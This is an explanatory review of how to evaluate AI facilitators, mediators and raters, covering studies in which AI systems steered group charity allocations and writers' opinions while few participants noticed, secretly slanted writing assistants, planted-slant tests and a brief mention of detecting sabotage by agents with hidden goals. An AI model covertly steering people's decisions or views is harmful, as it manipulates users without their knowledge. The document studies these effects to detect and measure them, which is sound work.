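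Simple mistakes can also change how money is allocated. In a discussion facilitated by GPT-5 mini, a participant who wanted 20% for a rainforest charity and 40% for Sudan typed "40-40-20", then added that the 20 was for the rainforest. The facilitator swapped the two figures, so its proposed compromise gave the rainforest 21% instead of the correct average of 14%, and time ran out four seconds later.

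Repetition doesn't fully explain the results. It could make allocations more volatile, but it would lower a charity's average share only if the facilitators mostly repeated proposals to give that charity a low share. The largest drop also came with the problem-spotter, which mainly asked questions, rather than with the summariser.

The steering result calls for some caution because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Nine charities and two facilitators make 18 comparisons, and a p-value below 0.001 remains significant even after a strict correction for that many. But the largest of 18 estimates is likely to exaggerate the true effect. The test also overstated the evidence if it treated three people who had just agreed on a split as three independent observations. A preregistered repeat that treated each group as one observation would resolve both problems.

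The experiments had no human facilitator either, so we can't tell from them whether a person doing the same job would have shifted the money as much. The discussions lasted only five minutes, and most groups had little to argue about. Longer discussions might give people time to notice and resist a repeated number, or give the AI more chances to repeat it.

### Feeling included and being included

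Participants preferred having a facilitator (p < 0.001), especially those who said the outcome mattered to them. Many praised the facilitators for making the discussion more inclusive, a theme in 90 explanations from people who preferred the summariser and 106 from people who preferred the problem-spotter. Those who preferred no facilitator did not mention inclusiveness.

Participation did not become more equal with a facilitator. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the problem-spotter, and these differences could be due to chance. People sent 14 messages per round with a facilitator and 15 without one. In the experiment that compared models, Gemini wrote 82% of the words in its discussions.

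Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which goes a little beyond their data. After each round, people rated how heard and understood they had felt, and these ratings averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. So people described feeling more included when they explained their preferences, but their ratings of the rounds were no higher with a facilitator. Participation was also fairly even to begin with, at about five messages each, give or take one or two.

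In addition to counting messages, an evaluator can compare each member's initial allocation with the group's final one. Message counts don't measure influence, since a talkative person may persuade nobody. If quiet members consistently end up further from what they wanted than talkative members do, the facilitator has not given them an equal say.

*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 Korean groups, each with three people in senior roles and one in a junior role. Junior members participated more when an AI passed on their views, but they felt less safe and less satisfied because the seniors discounted messages from a machine. The groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time across all conditions, including those without AI.

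### Writing assistants with an opinion

An AI can also influence a deliberation before it begins, by helping people write down what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by asking 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

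Sentences written with either assistant were about twice as likely as unaided ones to support that assistant's side. The average opinion in the posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations. People's own views moved less, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

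Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% called the assistant's suggestions unbalanced when it shared their opinion, and 30% did when it disagreed with them. The study deliberately used a strong slant and a topic without entrenched camps, so these effects may be larger than an ordinary assistant would have on abortion or immigration.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) explain how the influence might work. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed logs of 1,291 more. Writers tended to switch from generating their own ideas to judging the AI's. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, because some writers went on to argue against it. Writers still felt in control because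 they could reject any sentence, but they could not choose which ideas the AI offered.

A larger follow-up in 2026, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, used more divisive questions, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments, and those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of the people with AI help still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that people who used none of the suggested text also shifted, and that warning participants before or after made no difference. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the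 suggestions moved people more than pre-written arguments did.

Ordinary AI assistants also distort opinions, without anyone deliberately biasing them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 UK adults write paragraphs on political questions in 2025. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the person could edit it. People edited the AI's version only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. To readers who didn't know which version was which, the AI versions made the writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8).

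In a later experiment, telling the AI to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help. Choosing the most faithful of several drafts cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's version 49% of the time, down from 59%. Since they liked the more accurate version less, asking participants to approve a text is a weak safeguard.

The Habermas Machine avoids this particular problem, because people write their own paragraphs first. Habermolt, where agents write them, is more exposed.

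### Comparing groups with and without the AI

The most direct test is to randomly assign some groups to discuss without the AI, then compare decisions option by option. For each option,

steering estimate = average final share with the AI − average final share without it

For the voting age, the shares would be the percentages who end up favouring 16, 17 or 18. An evaluator should choose the comparisons in advance and check that there are enough groups. If groups' final shares for an option have a standard deviation of 12 points, a test with 75 groups in each condition has about an 80% chance of detecting a 5.5-point shift. The same chance of detecting a 2-point shift would require about 560 groups in each condition.

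This comparison misses effects that cancel out. If a facilitator always favours whoever speaks first, it may push half the groups towards 16 and half towards 18, leaving the averages unchanged. The evaluator can check for this by testing whether the first proposal predicts the final decision more strongly when the AI is present.

A difference between the conditions also doesn't prove steering, because the AI may have helped people reason. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, could distinguish the two because their task had a correct answer. Groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates, and each member had information that the others lacked. Without AI, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate. With an AI that summarised, prompted quiet members and questioned hasty agreement, 56.5% did, although the AI hadn't been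 given the answer. Part of the gain may have come from the AI making groups more unanimous, but moving towards the right candidate is still an improvement. A shift of money away from a women's charity can't be checked this way, because there is no correct allocation to compare it with.

An evaluator can narrow down the cause by adding a condition in which the AI asks questions but never repeats a proposal. If the shift disappears, the repetition probably caused it. A comparison with a human facilitator would also be useful, since groups without a facilitator are not a neutral baseline and can be steered by a confident participant.

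### Giving several models the same input

Comparing models is much easier when each writes a statement from the same five paragraphs about the voting age than when each facilitates a live discussion. In a discussion, people's replies depend on what the AI has already written, so the evaluator has to freeze the transcript at some point and ask each model for its next message. The evaluator can then count which proposals each model repeats and which it leaves out, which may show that one model favours a side.

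This test can't detect a slant that all the models share. Suppose a fair statement would score 0.50 on a scale from opposing to supporting votes at 16. If three models write statements that score 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60, they look consistent even though all three lean toward support. A shared slant is a realistic possibility. Röttger and colleagues tested three models and never found two of them significantly distorting people's opinions or image in opposite directions, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found broadly similar biases across model families. The Habermas Machine's bias tests would also miss a lean common to every group.

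Asking a model for its own opinion is a poor way to detect how it steers other people. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions models express and how they tilt other people's posts. On atheism, the two went in opposite directions. To find a slant that the models share, an evaluator needs a comparison from outside the models, such as groups without AI, statements by human mediators from both sides, or the deliberative polls that DeliberationBench uses.

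### Swapping the sides

An AI mediator should treat three supporters and two opponents of votes at 16 just as it would treat three opponents and two supporters. To test this, the evaluator collects real opinions from both sides, matches them for length and clarity, and builds pairs of groups with the numbers reversed. If p is the position of the statement for one group, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and q is its position for the reversed group, then

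slant = (p + q − 1) / 2

An even-handed mediator has a slant of 0. If the statements score 0.62 and 0.46, the slant is 0.04 in favour of votes at 16. The evaluator should average over many pairs, and also reverse the wording of the question to detect a preference for "yes". For a charity discussion, the equivalent test is to swap the names of two charities throughout a frozen transcript and check whether the facilitator still makes the same proposals.

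Tsirtsis and colleagues came close to this test by using equal numbers of posts for and against each topic where they could. But they tested AI as an editor of single posts, not as a mediator between people.

Side-swapping can catch a slant that every model shares, provided the scoring doesn't have the same slant. If an AI scorer marks every statement 0.04 too low, the mediator in the example appears to have no slant. People from both sides should therefore score some of the statements. The test also misses distortions that affect both sides equally, such as making everyone sound more extreme or reducing every argument to a platitude.

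A result other than 0 doesn't always mean the mediator was unfair. The two sides' arguments differ, and one side may have used the evidence better. Lowering the voting age would also change the current rule, so a fair statement might need more words to explain how the change would work. The evaluator has to read the pairs with the largest gaps and judge whether the difference comes from what participants wrote.

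### Planting a slant on purpose

If none of these tests finds anything, the AI may be fair or the tests may be too weak. An evaluator can check whether the tests are too weak by running them on mediators built with a known slant. One version might repeat proposals for votes at 16 slightly more often than other proposals, another might repeat them twice as often, and a third might openly argue for them. The people running the tests shouldn't know which version they have. If they catch only the open advocate, finding no slant in the real mediator is very weak evidence that it is fair.

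Researchers have deliberately biased models to check their methods, though apparently not models acting as group mediators. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added increasingly conservative viewpoints to a model's instructions, its tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, which suggests that their scoring can detect bias. Jakesch and colleagues had people label the suggestions made by their biased assistants, and found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended side. Such labelling is useful because a model may not follow an instruction to be biased, in which case a failure to detect bias would not be evidence for or against the detection method.

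Tests that expose people to a deliberately slanted AI should use practice discussions that decide nothing, and the organisers should tell participants about the slant afterwards. Asking participants whether the AI seemed fair is not enough to detect steering, because most people in the writing experiments did not notice even a strong slant.

An evaluator can plant only the kinds of slant they have thought of. A test that catches a mediator repeating one side's proposals may miss a mediator that words that side's arguments slightly better. A test result also applies only to the version tested, including its instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the "Explain this post" feature on X, where the AI model Grok adds context to people's posts. Grok's context supported posts against abortion more often than posts for abortion rights. They traced the difference to a single guideline that X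 had given the model, so a mediator may need testing again after even a one-line change to its instructions.

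## Comparing ratings with a human panel that disagrees

An AI rater can be slanted, just as an AI mediator can, and evaluators usually check for this by comparing its ratings with people's. The comparison is harder when the people disagree. Suppose a panel of 100 compares the two answers about the father's promise, and 60 prefer the first and 40 prefer the second. One AI rater always picks the first answer. Another chooses randomly, with a 60% chance of picking the first.

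The first rater agrees with a randomly chosen panel member 60% of the time. The second agrees when both pick the first answer or both pick the second, which happens

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

or 52% of the time. If the evaluator treats the majority vote as a gold label, the gap is wider still, at 100% against 60%. Yet only the second rater matches the panel's rating distribution. A developer who replaced the panel with the first one would train its chatbot as if the 40 people did not exist.

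A score of 60% is the highest any rater could get on this item. The AI that ignores the minority agrees with panel members more often than they agree with each other, since any two of them agree only 51.5% of the time on average.

Which rater is better depends on what the ratings are for. A content filter has to show an answer or hide it, so it needs one decision per item. A developer who wants to know how the public would judge an answer needs the distribution of ratings. Even then, it would be more useful for the AI to report "60–40" than to convey the split through random picks.

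### Distance between distributions

Evaluators can get a distribution from an AI rater by asking it the same question many times, but a model may give the same answer every time, as Claude nearly always did in the voting study by Qi and colleagues. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking the AI to estimate what share of the panel chose each rating. The AI is then predicting the panel's ratings rather than giving its own, and evaluators can check its prediction against the actual shares.

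The simplest measure of the gap is the total variation distance. If pₖ is the share of the panel that chose option k and qₖ is the AI's share, then

total variation = ½ × sum over k of |pₖ − qₖ|

This is the share of ratings that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one of many that Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare:

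KL = sum over k of pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

For the panel that splits 60–40, the two measures give:

| AI's shares | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 30–70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 90–10 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 100–0 | 0.40 | infinite |

The AI that reports 30–70 gets the majority wrong, and the one that reports 90–10 nearly erases the minority. Total variation scores these errors as equally bad, while KL scores the second as worse, so choosing between the measures is partly a value judgement. On a seven-point scale, neither measure accounts for how far apart the ratings are, so an AI that turns every 7 into a 6 scores as badly as one that turns every 7 into a 1. The earth mover's distance is better there because it counts how many steps the ratings would have to move.

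The panel's split is also only an estimate of the population's. If 60% of the population prefers the first answer, two random panels of 100 will differ by 5 or 6 percentage points on average, and two panels of five will differ by about 24. An AI whose split differs by 5 points from that of a panel of 100 is therefore doing about as well as a second panel would. With three or five ratings per item, which is common, the evaluator can't tell much about any single item and has to average over many.

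Evaluators should measure the distance between the AI's split and the panel's on each item, then average those distances. Suppose the panel splits 90–10 on one pair of answers and 30–70 on another, and the AI reports 60–40 for both. The AI's average split matches the panel's exactly, but it is off by 30 percentage points on each item.

### Comparing the AI with a left-out human

It is hard to know how small a distance is small enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the panel's own members as the yardstick. The evaluator leaves out one person, j, and checks how many of the remaining people gave each item the same rating as the AI, and how many gave it the same rating as j. Over all the items this produces two numbers:

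ρ(AI) = share of items on which the AI matches the others at least as well as j does

ρ(j) = share of items on which j matches the others at least as well as the AI does

A tie counts towards both ρ(AI) and ρ(j). The AI beats panel member j if ρ(AI) is significantly higher than ρ(j) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the AI being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts. The evaluator repeats the test for every panel member, corrects for multiple comparisons, and passes the AI if it beats at least half the panel.

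The test needs only three people and often only 50 to 100 items. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some version of the instructions. The test is useful for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a restaurant review, where people mostly agree and their disagreements are mostly mistakes.

On a divided panel, however, the test favours the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that an AI that always gives the majority's rating gets a perfect ρ(AI) against everyone. Suppose ten people rate many pairs of answers, and the same six always outvote the same four. If the evaluator leaves out one of the six, five of that camp and four of the other remain. An AI that gives the minority's answer then matches four people while the left-out person matches five, so the AI loses on that item. The two AI raters from the opening example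 would do as follows, with ε at 0.1 and plenty of items:

| | Always gives the majority's answer | Reproduces the 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Against each of the six | ρ(AI) = 1, ρ(j) = 1 | ρ(AI) = 0.6, ρ(j) = 1 |
| Against each of the four | ρ(AI) = 1, ρ(j) = 0 | ρ(AI) = 1, ρ(j) = 0.4 |
| People beaten | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The second rater fails because the camps are stable. If a different six people formed the majority each time, it would pass too. But we should expect stable camps on moral questions if people apply their values consistently.

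For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to some raters, such as people from minority groups, or to items where a single person flags a problem. This could work for hate speech, where whose objections a majority might miss is fairly clear. For the father's promise, someone would first have to decide whether carers, elderly parents or people who take promises seriously deserve extra weight.

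A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), no longer requires the same people to rate every item. The evaluator repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, swaps one for the AI's rating and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The AI passes if the swap raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. An AI that reproduced the split in human ratings on each item would leave alpha about the same, so it could pass even if the human raters fell into stable camps.

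Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Choosing the best instructions for each model raised this to 95. In 49 of the 71 passes, replacing a person with the AI increased agreement. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI was a better choice than another person from the same pool. This interpretation is reasonable if the raters are all trying to find the same answer, but on a contested value question, agreement may rise only because the AI sides with the majority. In their simulation of two groups with different views, an AI that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel.

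They offer two variants of the test for such cases. One runs the test separately within each group, and the other also fails an AI that *raises* agreement by more than the margin. The second variant can change the verdict on moral questions. On Scruples, a dataset of moral judgements, alpha was 0.38 among people and 0.45 after swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margin there is 0.1 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.062, and alpha rose by about 0.07, so Gemini would probably fail.

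Low agreement limits all versions of the test. Even an AI that answers at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets in which people chose between AI outputs fell below 0.2, although developers need this kind of rating to train chatbots.

### When a person would accept more than one rating

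The methods described so far assume that each person has one rating in mind. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a rater may find several ratings reasonable, which they call rating indeterminacy. It often comes from vague instructions. For example, a rater asked to pick the "better" answer about the promise might choose one if "better" means kinder to the exhausted son or daughter, and the other if it means fairer to the father.

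Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every option they would accept, which they call a response set. Here are two invented panels that look identical when each person has to pick one answer, assuming that people who accept both choose at random:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the first answer | 60 | 20 |
| Accept only the second answer | 40 | 0 |
| Accept either | 0 | 80 |
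| Pick the first if they must choose | 60 | 60 |
| Accept the first, in all | 60 | 100 |
| Accept the second, in all | 40 | 80 |

Panel A is deeply divided, while in panel B nobody objects to the first answer and only 20 people object to the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that an evaluator can't tell from forced choices which panel they have unless the form includes an option such as "both are acceptable".

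With response sets, the evaluator can compare acceptance rates:

error = average over items of the sum over options of (AI's acceptance rate − panel's acceptance rate)²

An AI that accepts both answers has an error of (1 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.52 on panel A but only (1 − 1)² + (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on panel B.

This can change which AI rater looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models, all now well behind the frontier, on 11 rating tasks. In judging whether comments were toxic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when ratings were compared using forced choices. Mistral Small ranked first when response sets were used, and by that standard Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

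Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets in this comparison, however, because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed various rates at which people who chose one option would also have accepted the other. The experiment therefore shows how badly a ranking can go wrong, but not how often it does. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items was enough to pick a model almost as good as the one picked by knowing the true relationship between them. Where only forced choices were available, KL divergence from the human distribution was often the best measure.

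Response sets distinguish people who would tolerate another answer from people who reject it, which is useful on contested value questions. They don't remove the disagreement in panel A, and like endorsement scores, they favour bland answers.

### Bridging

Another approach, which researchers call bridging, looks for items liked by people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on X in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the system's makers recalls wanting notes that would be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree".

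The software predicts how user u will rate note n. *Understanding Birdwatch*, an explainer that uses the system's original name, gives the formula as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this user is. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software estimates these positions from the pattern of ratings, so users don't have to state their politics. If the user and the note are on the same side, the product fᵤfₙ is positive and raises the predicted rating. The term iₙ is the support the note gets beyond what viewpoints explain.

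In the basic model, a note appears publicly once iₙ reaches 0.40, and it loses that status if iₙ later falls below 0.39. Suppose ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), μ is 0.3, every iᵤ is 0, and users sit at either −1 or +1. Of the people who rate two notes, 90% are at +1:

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| fₙ | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| iₙ | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Predicted rating from users at +1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
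| Predicted rating from users at −1 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Average rating | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Appears | No | Yes |

The partisan note has the higher average, and would win a simple vote, only because so many of the raters were its supporters. An evaluator could use iₙ in the same way for chatbot answers, and check whether an AI rater prefers answers with high iₙ to those that please only the larger group.

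Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that bridging gives all raters equal influence once the model has allowed for ideology. A careless rater then counts as much as a careful one, so the system needs more ratings to get a reliable result and is easier to manipulate. For instance, a group could rate many unimportant notes the way its opponents do, so that the model places its members on the other side of the scale. Their support for the group's own notes would then count as support from opponents. One possible remedy is to give more weight to people whose past ratings have been consistent, whether or not they side with the majority.

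The basic model also places raters on a single scale of viewpoints, so it captures the main divide among them but not others. On X, that divide is largely political. Opinion on the father's promise might instead divide people who have cared for a parent from people who haven't, and an answer could appeal to both left and right but offend those who have.

A note with a high iₙ can still be false, because people on both sides can share a mistaken belief. Bridging can also favor bland answers, since every frank answer may have a low iₙ when a question divides people.

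### AI raters that deliberate together

If several AI raters disagree, a developer could let them discuss the item and agree on a rating. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested this with groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds, trying to agree. Afterwards, each model gave a second private answer.

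In one study, groups of three models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs of jars holding between 38 and 589 disks. The groups' agreed estimates were more accurate than the average of their members' first estimates. The squared error on a logarithmic scale fell from 0.195 to 0.164, which means a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of about 2.8. Models that saw each other's estimates without discussing them also improved, but by less. Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from deliberating.

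In another study, the models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had rejected half of them. The evaluators measured the ratings' accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Deliberation again brought the ratings closer to the reviewers' verdicts, though the gain within each group was small (about 0.25 standard deviations).

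This second study seems closer to a contested value question because the standard is human judgement rather than a count of disks. But the conference had chosen the other half of the papers for talks, which only a small minority of submissions receive. The sample left out ordinary acceptances, so it probably contained few of the borderline papers that divide reviewers most. Each paper also had only one verdict to match, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models captured any disagreement among the reviewers.

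In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) started with 3,272 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. They selected the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate them, usually in pairs. A verdict could blame the post's writer, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information.

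In one format, the two models in each pair answered at the same time, read each other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT changed its first verdict on 3.1% of the dilemmas when paired with Claude and on 0.6% when paired with Gemini. When paired with GPT, Claude changed its first verdict on 28.2% and Gemini on 41.2%.

GPT and Gemini reached agreement on 82.6% of the 1,000 dilemmas, but this figure overstates the success of their deliberation because they agreed from the start on 536. They reached agreement later on another 290. GPT changed its verdict only six times, so at least 284 of these later agreements were on its opening verdict. GPT also tended to emphasize personal autonomy and direct communication, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathy. GPT's values therefore largely decided the outcome of deliberation.

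In the other format, the models took turns, so that the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT and Gemini now conformed strongly compared with Claude, and the order of speaking shaped their verdicts. GPT would hardly ever abandon a verdict it had already given, but it was quite ready to adopt one that it read first. Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate these tendencies with a statistical model in which

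log-odds of a verdict = model's usual preference + effect of the dilemma + α × (1 if the model gave that verdict last round) + γ₁ × (number who gave it in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (number who gave it earlier in this round)

A large α means a model sticks to its own verdict, and a large γ₁ or γ₂ means it follows the others. Developers who use a group of AI raters on moral questions should at least run the discussion in several orders and report how often the verdict changes.

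### How far success on questions with answers carries over

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that if deliberation improves judgement where the truth is known, it may also do so where the truth is unknown. They tested this on detecting sabotage by AI agents and on forecasting the 2026 football World Cup, and deliberation helped in both cases. These are good tests of judgement about unknown answers, but each question still had an answer, since the agent either was or wasn't pursuing a hidden goal and one of the teams was going to win. No later event will settle who was right about the father's promise.

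Averaging improves estimates of the disks because some models guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. Discussion can also help if one model points out something another missed. When 60 people think the promise has lapsed and 40 think it still binds, their differences aren't errors in estimating an agreed number. Discussion may still correct a factual mistake, such as a false belief about what home care costs, so that part of its benefit should carry over. But an AI that is good at spotting factual mistakes may not be good at weighing a promise against exhaustion.

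The evidence for the replacement tests has the same limit. Omar and colleagues could check their test against gold labels on one dataset, of photographs of everyday objects. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works for naming what is in a picture, but it doesn't show that an AI that passes on moral questions has sound moral judgement.

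Deliberation can make an AI panel match people less closely. Suppose three AI raters judge the two answers about the promise separately, and two choose the first. Their 67–33 split is close to the human panel's 60–40, with a total variation distance of 0.07. If they then talk until they all agree on the first answer, the split becomes 100–0 and the distance rises to 0.40. Collecting private ratings afterwards may not restore the variety, since private ratings matched the agreed score exactly on 82 of the 100 conference papers.

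One way round this is to have the models deliberate about how the human panel will split, which is a question that does have an answer. They could discuss which considerations people would find persuasive, agree on a forecast such as 55–45, and be scored once the panel has voted. The gains from the jar experiment might well carry over to that task. The models would then predict people's moral judgements without replacing them.

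### Drift towards an earlier score

AI raters' scores can also shift when the raters are shown an earlier rating, even without a discussion. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition the models received only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another they also received an attempt number, a note that the text was a revision, and a "prior score" below 4 that the researchers had picked at random.

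The text was the same either way, so this is a consistency test and needs no gold labels. For seven of the eight models, the average score fell by more than the choice of texts could explain. Five of the eight show the range:

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
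| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

It is less clear that the prior score itself changed the ratings. When GPT-4.1 scored one piece of creative writing, its rating fell by 0.64 and hardly depended on whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, by contrast, each extra point in the prior score raised its rating by about 0.27. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a version with an irrelevant number to separate the effect of the score from that of the other added lines.

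Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the extra lines did not solve the problem on the summary. Its ratings stopped following the number, but they still fell by 0.46, compared with 0.43 without the warning. When it was asked to reason step by step, they fell by 0.63. The warning worked better in a second experiment, which used business messages that people had sorted into three categories of rule compliance and extra lines that contained a wrong label. Without the warning, GPT-4.1 switched to that label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly on its own, and its overall accuracy fell by 7.8 points. With the warning, accuracy didn't fall on average.

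If an AI sees the panel's majority label before it rates an item, its agreement with the panel may rise without any improvement in its judgement. The safest remedy is to leave out earlier ratings. Developers may overlook some of them, such as the score attached to a reference answer, which *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists among the details that can shift an AI rater's results.

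An evaluator can measure how much an earlier rating sways the AI on a contested question by telling it in half of the trials that an earlier rater preferred the first answer about the promise, and in the other half that the rater preferred the second. If the AI picks the first answer in 70% of trials when told the rater preferred it, and in 50% when told the rater preferred the second, the invented rating has shifted its choices by 20 percentage points.

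## How AI help changes human ratings

An earlier rating can sway human raters as well as AI raters, and in AI-aided rating it often comes from an AI. But a suggested rating is only one kind of help. An assistant could give someone who is judging the two answers about the father's promise any of the following:

- search results, such as links to pages about dementia and home care
- evidence, meaning quotations that the AI has picked from those pages
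- reasoning, such as an argument that the promise has lapsed because nobody foresaw the illness
- a verdict, such as "The first answer is better"
- a confidence score, such as "80%"
- a debate, in which the AI makes a case for each answer

The main danger is over-reliance, where people follow the AI's help when they would have judged better without it. The best measurements come from fact-checking, where evaluators can tell which judgement was better.

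### Fact-checking with different kinds of help

Jain and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to split a sentence into factual claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict, using its share of the remaining runs as the AI's confidence. The AI's verdicts matched the gold labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual unaided raters and 80.6% for their majority votes.

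The AI was much less accurate when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used people's majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest. This combined system reached 89.3%, higher than either people or the AI alone. But they chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to inflate the result.

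They then tested whether an assistant could improve people's ratings of the 280 hard sentences, even though the AI was worse at them than people were. Ten separate groups, with about 72 raters each, took part. One group had no help and the other nine each had a different kind. Five of the ten show the pattern:

| Help shown | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
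|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The other figures in the fourth row imply the 45%.)

Showing raters the evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). It improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were the most accurate when the AI was right, but they followed the AI so often when it was wrong that their overall accuracy hardly improved.

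Jain and colleagues define the two kinds of error like this:

under-reliance = share of aided ratings that are wrong when the AI is right

over-reliance = share of aided ratings that are wrong when the AI is wrong − the same share for unaided ratings

With evidence alone, over-reliance was 36.0 − 38.5 = −2.5 points, which is not significantly different from zero. With the reasoning and verdict added, it was about 55 − 38.5, or roughly 17 points. A verdict with a confidence score also caused significant over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but the drop was too small to rule out chance. This doesn't show that giving only a verdict is safe.

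Raters in the debate group saw two full write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't. These raters' accuracy did not differ significantly from that of unaided raters, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the debate, which contained about twice as much text as the next longest form of help. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue both sides, so this is a poor test of how much a good debate could help.

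Paying raters for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance on the AI. In another experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

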